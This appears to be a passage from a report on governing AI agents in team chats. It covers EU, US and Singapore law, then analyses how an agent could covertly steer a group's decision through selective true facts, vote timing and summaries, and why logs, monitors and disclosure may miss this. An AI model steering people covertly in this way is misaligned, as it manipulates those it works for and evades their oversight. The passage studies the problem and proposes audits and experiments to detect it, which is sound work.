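A breach can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore oversee Claude Tag, while a national authority would usually oversee a start-up's agent built on another company's model.

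### Summarising a thread or evaluating a colleague

The Act places much heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The employment uses listed in its Annex III include allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance and behaviour. Frequently interrupting a team therefore does not by itself make an agent high-risk, but scoring the team's members does, even if the agent rarely interrupts.

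The European Commission published its interpretation of the high-risk category in May 2026, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Two of the Commission's employment examples are close to a chat agent. A law firm's system is high-risk because it scores associates partly on how responsive they are to emails and uses the score to distribute client work. A courier company's system that detects parcels off their expected route and informs the employee in charge is not high-risk, because it supports workers in their tasks and any monitoring of them is incidental.

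Applied to the launch agent, these examples suggest the following:

| Task | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a thread for someone who was away | Not high-risk | The agent evaluates nobody |
| Point out that a plan lacks a security review | Not high-risk | Like the parcel alert, this concerns the work |
| Tell someone privately that their messages sound harsh | Unclear | The agent assesses behaviour, but only the person concerned sees the result |
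| Give a manager a weekly list of who replies slowest | High-risk | The agent monitors and evaluates workers |
| Assign bugs to whoever has replied fastest | High-risk | The agent allocates tasks by individual behaviour |

Having the manager check the weekly list wouldn't change its status. Human involvement is one of the duties that follow from the classification but doesn't affect it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, for example by evaluating their reliability. The category also covers freelancers, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, so it includes the contractor in the channel.

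An employer can make an ordinary agent high-risk with a single instruction. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way takes on the duties of a provider. For example, an administrator who adds "report who replies slowest" to the channel's instructions could, perhaps without realising it, make the employer responsible for the technical documentation of another company's product.

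Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned a few practices outright. One is inferring workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A meeting agent that detects irritation in someone's voice and suggests a break could violate this ban. Team Agent judged the mood of a chat from text, which is not biometric data, so the ban would not have covered its message about the sarcastic joke. Another ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort the decisions of a person or group, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An agent that nudged a team from March to April would rarely meet that condition.

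### Duties that start in December 2027

The high-risk rules for employment were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management. Because of the postponement, an employer whose agent evaluates staff does not yet have any of the following duties.

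Once the rules apply, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and the provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs are meant to help providers, employers and authorities trace risks. The duty doesn't give colleagues a right to read them, and it doesn't clearly require an entry each time the agent stays silent.

The employer must also assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it. The system's design must let them override its output and stop it safely. The law comes close to requiring an off switch, but the employer decides who can use it, and an engineer who wants the agent to stay quiet may not have that authority.

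The AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to get their agreement. German law goes further by giving works councils a say over technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. An employer who can't reach agreement with the council has to go to a conciliation board. This gives employees some collective power over an agent that reads their chat, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk.

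Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an employer bases a decision that affects them on a high-risk system's output. The employer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems start in December 2027, so it probably has no practical effect in employment before then. Even afterwards, it would help someone who lost a promotion because of the weekly list, but not a product manager who wants to know why the agent posted message 40.

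Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to the European Union, if a high-risk system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Chat agents change often. Within two months of launching Claude Tag, Anthropic replaced the part that controlled when it spoke. Providers and authorities will probably argue about whether a new model counts as a significant change.

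### What the GDPR already gives the colleagues

The GDPR applies to any agent that processes personal data, whatever the agent's risk class. It covers the launch agent as soon as the agent reads a message with a name attached. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left GDPR rights intact.

Under Article 15, the product manager can ask her employer for a copy of her personal data, which it must normally provide within a month. The copy should include what the agent has stored about her and the passages of its transcripts that relate to her. The employer has to protect other people's rights, so it may remove her colleagues' remarks. She could find out that the agent recorded her as "often late with reviews", but probably not what it privately suggested to an engineer, unless the suggestion concerned her. If the note is inaccurate, she can have it corrected under Article 16.

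The employer also needs a legal basis for letting the agent read the channel. Regulators are sceptical of employees' consent because people find it hard to refuse their employer, so a European employer could not safely rely only on signed agreements like those in the Team Agent trial. Many employers would instead rely on their legitimate interests. Employees can then object under Article 21 of the GDPR on grounds relating to their own situation, and the employer must stop processing their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This is the closest the GDPR comes to a right to make an agent stop reading, but each person has to argue their own case, and an agent can't easily follow a conversation while skipping one participant.

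Article 22 is better known but less useful here. It protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such a decision under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Most interventions in a chat don't meet both conditions for this protection. After message 40, the colleagues still choose the launch date themselves, so the decision isn't solely automated. When the agent moves a meeting, it makes the decision by itself, but the effect of a changed appointment isn't significant enough.

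A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person approves it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent that scores employees could come under Article 22 if their manager nearly always follows the scores when deciding whose hours to cut.

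### Agents that listen to meetings

An agent such as Jarvis has to process everyone's speech to notice a mistake. US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, but about a dozen states require more. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. People there can claim $5,000 per violation, so four colleagues who hadn't agreed could together seek $20,000 over a single meeting.

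Lawsuits over AI notetakers are testing how these laws apply. In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued the transcription company Otter.ai in federal court in California. According to the complaint, Otter's notetaker recorded Brewer, who had no Otter account, on a Zoom call without Brewer's consent, and the company used such recordings to train its software. In December 2025, Katelin Cruz sued another notetaking company, Fireflies.AI, in Illinois, alleging that it collected participants' voiceprints without the written consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires.

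The February 2025 ruling in *Ambriz v. Google* shows why the provider's contract may matter. The lawsuit was about Google software that listened to customer-service calls. A federal judge let it proceed because Google was allegedly able to use the conversations for its own purposes, whether or not it did. By this reasoning, a provider that can train its models on a team's meetings is more like an eavesdropper than a tape recorder. Other courts have asked instead whether a company actually used the recordings, which would protect more providers.

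Microsoft's Facilitator raises the same problem of consent, because one participant can add it to a meeting with people from other companies. The agent's name in the participant list is weak evidence that everyone has agreed. A clear announcement is better, provided latecomers hear it too and anyone who objects can have the agent removed. Employers in Germany should be especially careful, because recording private speech without permission can be a crime there.

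### Why American bot laws rarely reach a team chat

American disclosure rules mostly protect customers and voters. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and members of regulated professions must disclose it unasked in certain high-risk dealings. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots used in trade that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a person.

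None of these laws would normally require the launch agent to identify itself to the five colleagues, because it isn't selling them anything and they aren't its customers. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, excludes bots that businesses use only for their own operations. A supplier in the channel might have a better claim under Maine's law if the agent negotiated a purchase, but a supplier acting for a company may not count as a consumer.

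California also forbids AI systems to imply that they hold a health-care licence, one of the false credentials that 404 Media found. That rule does not cover an agent that falsely writes "Security requires a delay".

Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data for four years if it comes from automated systems that make or help make employment decisions. The weekly list of slow repliers could fall under this rule if the manager used it to decide on promotions, but an ordinary reminder about a security review would not.

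### Singapore's framework and the work on agent identity

On 22 January 2026, Singapore published guidance specifically for AI agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers companies that buy agents as well as those that build them. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it a living document and announces further guidelines on testing in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

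The framework recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks for an agent and limit its autonomy before deploying it. According to Fintech News Singapore's summary, they should restrict which services the agent can reach and require human approval at certain checkpoints, especially before irreversible actions such as payments. The framework also recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to an accountable person or department, so that records of its actions can be traced to them. Under these recommendations, the launch agent could suggest moving the supplier meeting but would wait for approval before cancelling a booking that could not be restored. The recommendations do not specify which of the five colleagues should give that approval.

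Technical standards for agent identity are less advanced. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a general internet standard from 2020, already lets a digital access pass identify both a program and the person it acts for. This works when an engineer asks for a chart, but nobody requested message 40, so the pass could identify only the agent.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, control their access, and trace their actions to the people who authorised them. The paper proposes a demonstration project and creates no duties.

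OpenAI set out most of these measures before products like Claude Tag existed. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) recommended limiting what agents can do, requiring approval for consequential actions, making their activity legible to users, tracing each agent to someone accountable, and ensuring that people can always interrupt it. The paper divides responsibility among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, and the user. It is unclear who the user is in the launch channel. The engineer who wrote the standing instruction has the best claim to be the user, but the product manager and a guest may have just as much reason to interrupt the agent.

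### What is binding, advisory or missing

| Safeguard | Binding now | Binding later, or advisory | What these rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the agent | EU: notice of direct interaction with an AI, unless obvious. US states: mainly consumer dealings | Singapore: transparency towards users | Notice under Article 50 that an agent reads without replying; the source of ideas it suggests privately |
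| Explaining its role and reasons | California: no false health-care licences | EU, in practice from December 2027: explanations of significant decisions based on high-risk systems | The reason for an ordinary intervention; false claims to speak for another team |
| Keeping and opening the log | GDPR: access to one's own data. California: four years for data used in employment decisions | EU, from December 2027: six months for high-risk systems. US concept paper: tracing actions to people | A right of ordinary members to read the whole log; a record of silences |
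| Challenging an intervention | GDPR: correction of inaccurate personal data; human review of some automated decisions | EU, from December 2027: overseers who can override a high-risk system | Review of a badly timed message; an undo button for its effects |
| Muting or removing the agent | GDPR: a right to object in some cases. Germany: works councils' say over monitoring technology | EU, from December 2027: overseers who can stop a high-risk system. OpenAI's 2023 paper: interruption by the user | A right of any member or guest to mute the agent |
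| Limiting its authority | EU: bans on some emotion recognition and harmful manipulation. US and Germany: limits on recording | Singapore: restricted access and human approval for irreversible actions | Whose instructions the agent follows when colleagues disagree; whether it may vote |

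## Can the safeguards stop an agent from steering a group?

An agent could nudge the launch team from March to April without lying, and it would rarely break the law by doing so. Suppose the team's documents list ten risks of launching in March and ten of launching in April, all about equally serious. Over two weeks, the agent raises two of the April risks and nine of the March ones, such as two engineers being on leave and a part arriving only four days before the launch. All 11 messages are true, polite and relevant. But the agent never mentions that a supplier raises its prices in April or that a competitor's product comes out that month.

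Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measure this kind of selection by comparing how much of the evidence on each side a text includes. If $F^+$ is the set of facts that favour the agent's goal, $F^-$ the set of facts against it, and $I^+$ and $I^-$ the facts it mentions from each, the score is

$$\psi = \frac{|I^+|}{|F^+|} - \frac{|I^-|}{|F^-|}.$$

The risks of launching in March are reasons to launch in April, so the agent scores $9/10 - 2/10 = 0.7$. An agent that mentioned the same share of both lists would score 0.

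The colleagues will also think of some risks themselves. If they would raise a share $s$ of each list without the agent's help, they also raise that share of the risks it left out, and the gap between the shares of March and April risks that the group hears about shrinks to $0.7(1-s)$. With $s = 0.4$, the group hears about 94% of the March risks and 52% of the April ones. A team is therefore harder to steer if it also looks for risks itself.

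An agent can steer a group without anyone intending it. An administrator who tells the agent to "prevent rushed launches" has given it a goal that favours April. Giannouris and colleagues tested how such goals affect 12 model configurations. Each model received three facts for a decision and three against, and wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolments. Across 160 scenarios, the goal hardly affected which facts appeared, and the largest change in any model's selection score was 0.03. But facts that favoured the goal tended to appear earlier, and the wording became more favourable to it, for example by putting "just" before a cost.

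A summary has room for all six facts, though. An agent limited to two posts a day can make ten in a working week, so if each post covers one risk, it can mention at most half of the 20 risks and has to choose which ones.

### When to vote and whom to repeat

An agent can also steer without mentioning any facts, by choosing when to ask for a decision. Suppose the colleagues' opinions shift during an afternoon, and at any moment there is a 30% chance that most of them favour April. If they vote at a fixed time, April wins 30% of the time. If the agent checks five times and suggests a vote as soon as April leads, the chance rises to $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$, assuming the checks are independent. Real opinions change more slowly, so the checks wouldn't be independent and the gain would be smaller. Few people would suspect the agent of steering, because "Shall we decide?" is usually a helpful question.

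Summaries give the agent a third opportunity to steer the group, even by accident, because it has to choose whose points to repeat. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research finding that language models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of contributions. In the launch channel, the agent could leave the one engineer who still wants a March launch out of its summary just because the other four wrote more.

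### Do agents change what groups decide?

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five people each chose a city for a sporting event. The full set of facts favoured a city called Eldoron, but each member saw only some of the facts, and those favoured Myloria. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. About 70 groups worked without help, 71 saw a written reminder to share information, 70 had a human facilitator, and 70 had GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any facts about the cities.

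GPT-4o changed what people talked about. Groups that had its help mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and every member contributed something new in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the others. But only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without help. With so few groups, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the study can't rule out a sizeable effect on the decision in either direction.

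A newer experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), did find an effect. In it, 138 groups of three worked on a similar hiring puzzle. After each message, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue against an emerging consensus. It acted only if the best option scored above 70 out of 100. GPT-5 didn't know which candidate was best either, yet the share of groups that unanimously chose the right one rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. The result was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

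Several differences could explain why this facilitator succeeded. The model was newer and chose when to intervene. Members also started out with different favourites, so they had no shared first choice to overcome. Part of the gain may simply reflect more agreement, since groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously at all.

The experiment shows how much an agent can influence a group without supplying any facts. GPT-5 used its three moves to help, but an agent that favoured one outcome could use the same moves selectively. To steer a group towards April, for example, it could argue against the consensus whenever the group settled on March and stay silent when it settled on April. Córdova and colleagues didn't test this.

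Even a facilitator without an aim can push a group in one direction. In the larger of the two studies in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 225 groups of three divided donations among charities, with real money at stake. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one version of the facilitator, and 3.8 points less with another, than with no facilitator. Three charities shared each budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average share. The groups didn't agree more closely than before. The transcripts suggest that the facilitator made members' proposals, including unusual ones, look more official by restating them.

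The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. They compared nine charities under two facilitators, making 18 comparisons. If the test's assumptions hold, chance alone would produce at least one difference as clear as these in about 2% of such studies. Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because it seemed inclusive, although participation did not become more equal. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the shift.

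Ratings were also a poor guide over a longer period. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams through five weekly sessions with an AI agent. The agent challenged quick agreement in nine teams and encouraged quiet members in the other eight. Students adapted their language to the agent's role from the first session. They rated the encouraging agent less helpful than the challenging one throughout, yet its teams began with a lower opinion of their own collaboration than the other teams and ended with a higher one. The study had no teams without an agent and focused on language and opinions, so it doesn't show whether the agent changed any decisions. But the paper cites earlier single-session work in which an AI teammate changed groups' moral decisions.

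Some experiments have concealed the agent. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), groups of three included one or two AI members with ordinary names and a supportive or contrarian manner. These agents changed how the teams worked together even when people didn't detect them. *Learning to Lie* (2025) went further and put a deliberately harmful AI adviser into human teams playing a strategy game.

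None of these experiments gave an agent a hidden aim and restricted it to true statements, as in the launch example. The only evidence on such agents comes from conversations between one person and one AI.

### What one-to-one experiments add

A model that sticks to the truth can still mislead. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a model that had to argue for conspiracy theories using only true statements. In 14.8% of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did, it had 64% of the persuasive effect of a model without this restriction. It emphasised suggestive facts and left out their context.

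Agents can steer experts too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each of four analytical decisions, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance.

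By contrast, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The chatbot had little effect because the subject rarely came up. Chatbots that argued openly were highly persuasive. A group agent would have more opportunities to persuade than the secret chatbot did, because the launch team discusses the date almost every day.

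Persuaders who are free to lie also seldom mislead people without making false statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. Studies of this kind therefore reveal little about an agent that chooses which true facts to present.

It is also unclear how these results carry over to a group. If one engineer believes a one-sided argument, a colleague may know the missing fact and point it out. But the engineer may also pass the argument on, and colleagues who might have doubted the agent may trust him.

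### Eleven messages against the safeguards

Transparency lets the five colleagues know that an agent wrote the messages, and links let them check each risk against a document. Both work as intended here, but neither reveals the eight April risks that the agent left out. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot added new arguments to ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare, and it broadened the range of arguments even when "AI Moderator" appeared after its name. The bot's influence was good, but it shows that a labelled agent can still influence what people discuss. ProACT's messages would reveal even less, because Yang and colleagues leave out the agent's reason for speaking.

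The intervention log contains 11 entries, and a reviewer who read any one of them would approve it. The pattern appears only when somebody counts them. An even-handed agent that picked 11 of the 20 risks at random would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, only about 0.5% of the time:

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{2} + \binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{1}}{\binom{20}{11}} = \frac{920}{167{,}960} \approx 0.005.$$

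This is strong evidence that the agent selected risks unevenly, but not that it had an aim in doing so. The group favoured March at first, and an agent whose job is to question risky commitments would naturally concentrate on the date people were about to choose. The count also requires a list of all 20 risks, so the log has to include those the agent knew about and didn't mention. If the agent compiles that list itself, it can leave risks out of the list too.

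A smaller bias takes many more decisions to detect. Suppose an agent raises 60% of the risks on one side and 50% on the other. An auditor would need about 385 risks on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. With ten risks per option, that means 39 decisions, even if the agent's choices within each decision are independent. A single team might take years to make that many important decisions, but a company could combine the logs of all its teams.

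Better records would make this analysis easier. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a facilitator that gives its reasons and cites the rules it relied on every time it speaks or stays silent. The team tested it live with 154 groups of three. An auditor of the launch agent could use such records to count how often a rule about challenging quick agreement led to a message against March and how often it led to one against April.

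A second model could do some of the reading. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), a language model reads the record of a team's trivia rounds and judges whether the AI member is sabotaging the team. But trivia questions have right answers. The launch agent gave no wrong answers, so a monitor looking for falsehoods would not flag it.

Contestability fails for a simpler reason: somebody has to notice the bias first. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot covertly promoted certain products, and only 9.5% of participants could identify which ones. If each of the five colleagues independently had a 9.5% chance of noticing a bias, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.905^5 \approx 39\%$. But they all read the same messages, so they would probably miss the same things. The engineer who favours March, however,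 has a good reason to look for a bias.

Even then, his challenge is awkward to make. He can't point to a false message, and his colleagues may think he is complaining because he is losing the argument. Retracting any of the 11 messages wouldn't help. The right correction is to post the missing risks and let the group discuss the date again.

Limits on authority reduce the weight of an agent's messages. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed covert AI agents in a public forum and found that they claimed authority in nearly all their comments and presented themselves as speaking from experience in 64.7%. An agent that may not claim a status or a past it doesn't have would lose much of this authority, but it could still cite external sources, as those agents did in 74.8% of comments. A rule that only people may call a vote would stop the agent from manipulating the timing. None of these limits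 affects which nine risks the agent picks.

Some limits on an agent's access can even skew what it tells the group. Suppose eight of the April risks appear only in the supplier contracts, which only the product manager may open. An agent without access to them would raise at most two April risks, however fair it was. The restriction protects the contracts but leaves the group with a one-sided picture, and nobody would learn this from the messages. The agent could add a line such as "I can't read the supplier contracts, which may contain more April risks."

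Since each message is harmless by itself, a safeguard has to apply to the whole set. The simplest would be a shared list of risks with a column for each date. When the agent raised a risk, it would link to the list, and members could add to either column. The agent could still decide when to speak, but its selection would no longer determine what the group could easily see. The list would need a human owner and take time to maintain, so a team would want it only for important decisions.

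### People steer too

A defender of agents could reply that the product manager does the same thing. If she wants April, she mentions the risks of March, speaks to the undecided engineer before the meeting, and suggests a vote when the timing suits her. Companies accept this as ordinary persuasion. An agent may even do better, since people are not always impartial even when their job requires it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people found group statements written by an AI more impartial than those written by human mediators. It also warns that a mediator can end up "cooking the books" by unfairly silencing minority views.

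The agent also leaves a more complete record than a human colleague would tolerate. An auditor can count everything it said. The auditor can also give it the same conversation 50 times and see what it does if one fact changes, which is impossible with the product manager.

This reply is largely right about what is possible. An agent with a complete log is easier to check for bias than a person, and a team worried about steering should prefer an agent with such a log to one without. But the log helps only if somebody uses it, and Claude Tag's transcripts, for example, lack several details an auditor would need.

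The comparison with the product manager also leaves out two differences. Her colleagues know that she wants an April launch and can discount what she says, but they won't do the same for an agent that seems neutral. Colleagues' preferences also differ, so they partly cancel out, while a widely used agent brings the same preference to every channel. If it changed the outcome of 5% of 10,000 launch decisions, or 500, each team would see only its own.

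### An experiment with 340 groups

Researchers could directly measure how much the safeguards protect a group. In the closest existing design, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), individuals talk to a manipulative AI agent, and a randomly chosen half also see notes that point out its tactics. A group version could use a fictional product launch with three possible dates and five equally serious risks for each. Each of five participants would get a brief with one risk per date, so together they would know all 15.

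The researchers would pick one date at random for each group, and an agent that knows every risk would favour it. The agent would raise one risk of that date and four of each of the others, all of them true. Half the groups would see these messages without safeguards. The other half would also see the agent's role, a source for every claim, and a running count of the risks it had raised for each date. These groups could ask the agent what it had left out, and the agent could not suggest a vote.

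The main result would be the share of groups that choose the favoured date. Because the researchers pick that date at random, the share would be one third if the agent had no influence. Suppose it is 60% without safeguards and 45% with them. The agent would then have raised the share by about 27 percentage points without safeguards and 12 with them, so the safeguards would have removed a little over half of its influence.

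For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1 = 0.60$ to $p_2 = 0.45$ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of groups needed in each half is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4875}{0.0225} \approx 170.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the fall. With 70 groups in each half, as in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, that chance would be only about 44%, so failing to find an effect would be little evidence that there is none.

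Two halves of 170 groups each would need 1,700 participants, not many more than the 1,475 whom Alsobay and colleagues recruited. They paid 3.75 dollars per person, which would come to about 6,400 dollars here. They had to exclude 11% of their groups, for example because someone left early, so starting with about 190 groups in each half would be wise.

A third set of groups should have the safeguards and an even-handed agent. If these groups accused their agent of bias as often as groups whose agent was steering them, the safeguards would be making people suspicious instead of helping them recognise steering. A later trial could vary how stubborn the agent is, as *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) did in a task where students had to agree on descriptions of shapes.

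### Why 1,700 people are not 1,700 results

The calculation counts groups because each group makes one decision. Researchers may also want to ask every member privately which date they prefer. Five answers from one group carry less information than five from strangers, because the members have heard the same discussion. If each answer has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' answers have correlation $\rho$, the average of a group of $m$ has the variance

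$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

The term in brackets is the factor by which the researchers have to multiply the number of people they would need if everyone answered independently. For groups of five, starting from 170 people in each half, it gives:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Factor | People per half | Groups per half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 170 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 374 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 714 | 143 |
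| 1 | 5 | 850 | 170 |

If the five members of a group always agree, asking all of them adds no information, and the study needs 170 groups again. The correlation between members' answers is likely to be high after a discussion that ends in a joint decision. At a correlation of 0.8, 34 groups of five provide only about as much information as 40 independent people. Researchers who tested 34 groups and ignored the correlation could easily mistake the mood of a few groups for an effect of the safeguards.

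After the vote, the researchers should show each group all 15 risks and ask again. A group that keeps its choice after seeing the full list has endorsed the outcome and not lost much. The researchers also have to tell participants about the agent's aim afterwards, which some may dislike. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 people learned of a chatbot's hidden conversational goals after a month, and some felt empowered while others felt disenchanted.

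### Auditing an agent at work

A half-hour experiment can't show what happens after a year, when people know the agent well and have stopped checking its links. The participants also don't face the consequences of the launch date. Studying those conditions requires auditing agents in real teams.

The auditor could start with the agent's instructions, where a line such as "prevent rushed launches" would explain much of the steering. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* recommends independent audits of both instructions and behaviour. Auditing behaviour is necessary because a model can also acquire a preference in training, in which case its instructions would look harmless.

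The auditor could separate a preference from ordinary criticism by replaying the launch discussion with the colleagues' opinions reversed, so that most favour April from the start. An agent that simply questions the leading plan should now raise mainly the risks of April. If it still raises mainly the risks of March, it favours later launches whatever the group wants. The auditor would have to repeat this with many conversations, since one result could be chance.

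Replays show what the agent says but not whether people follow it. A company could find out by keeping the agent silent during a random half of its launch decisions and comparing how often teams choose the later date in each half. With 50 teams that each make one such decision a month, it would have 340 decisions to compare after about seven months. The company should leave out decisions where a missed warning could do serious harm.

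If teams with the agent clearly choose the later date more often, the agent may be steering them, or it may be telling them about problems they would otherwise have overlooked. The auditor could take a sample of these decisions, show the teams the risks that the agent left out, and ask whether they would still make the same choice. The company could also check which launches went well. Logs alone are not enough for the audit, because only the teams can say whether they endorse the later dates.
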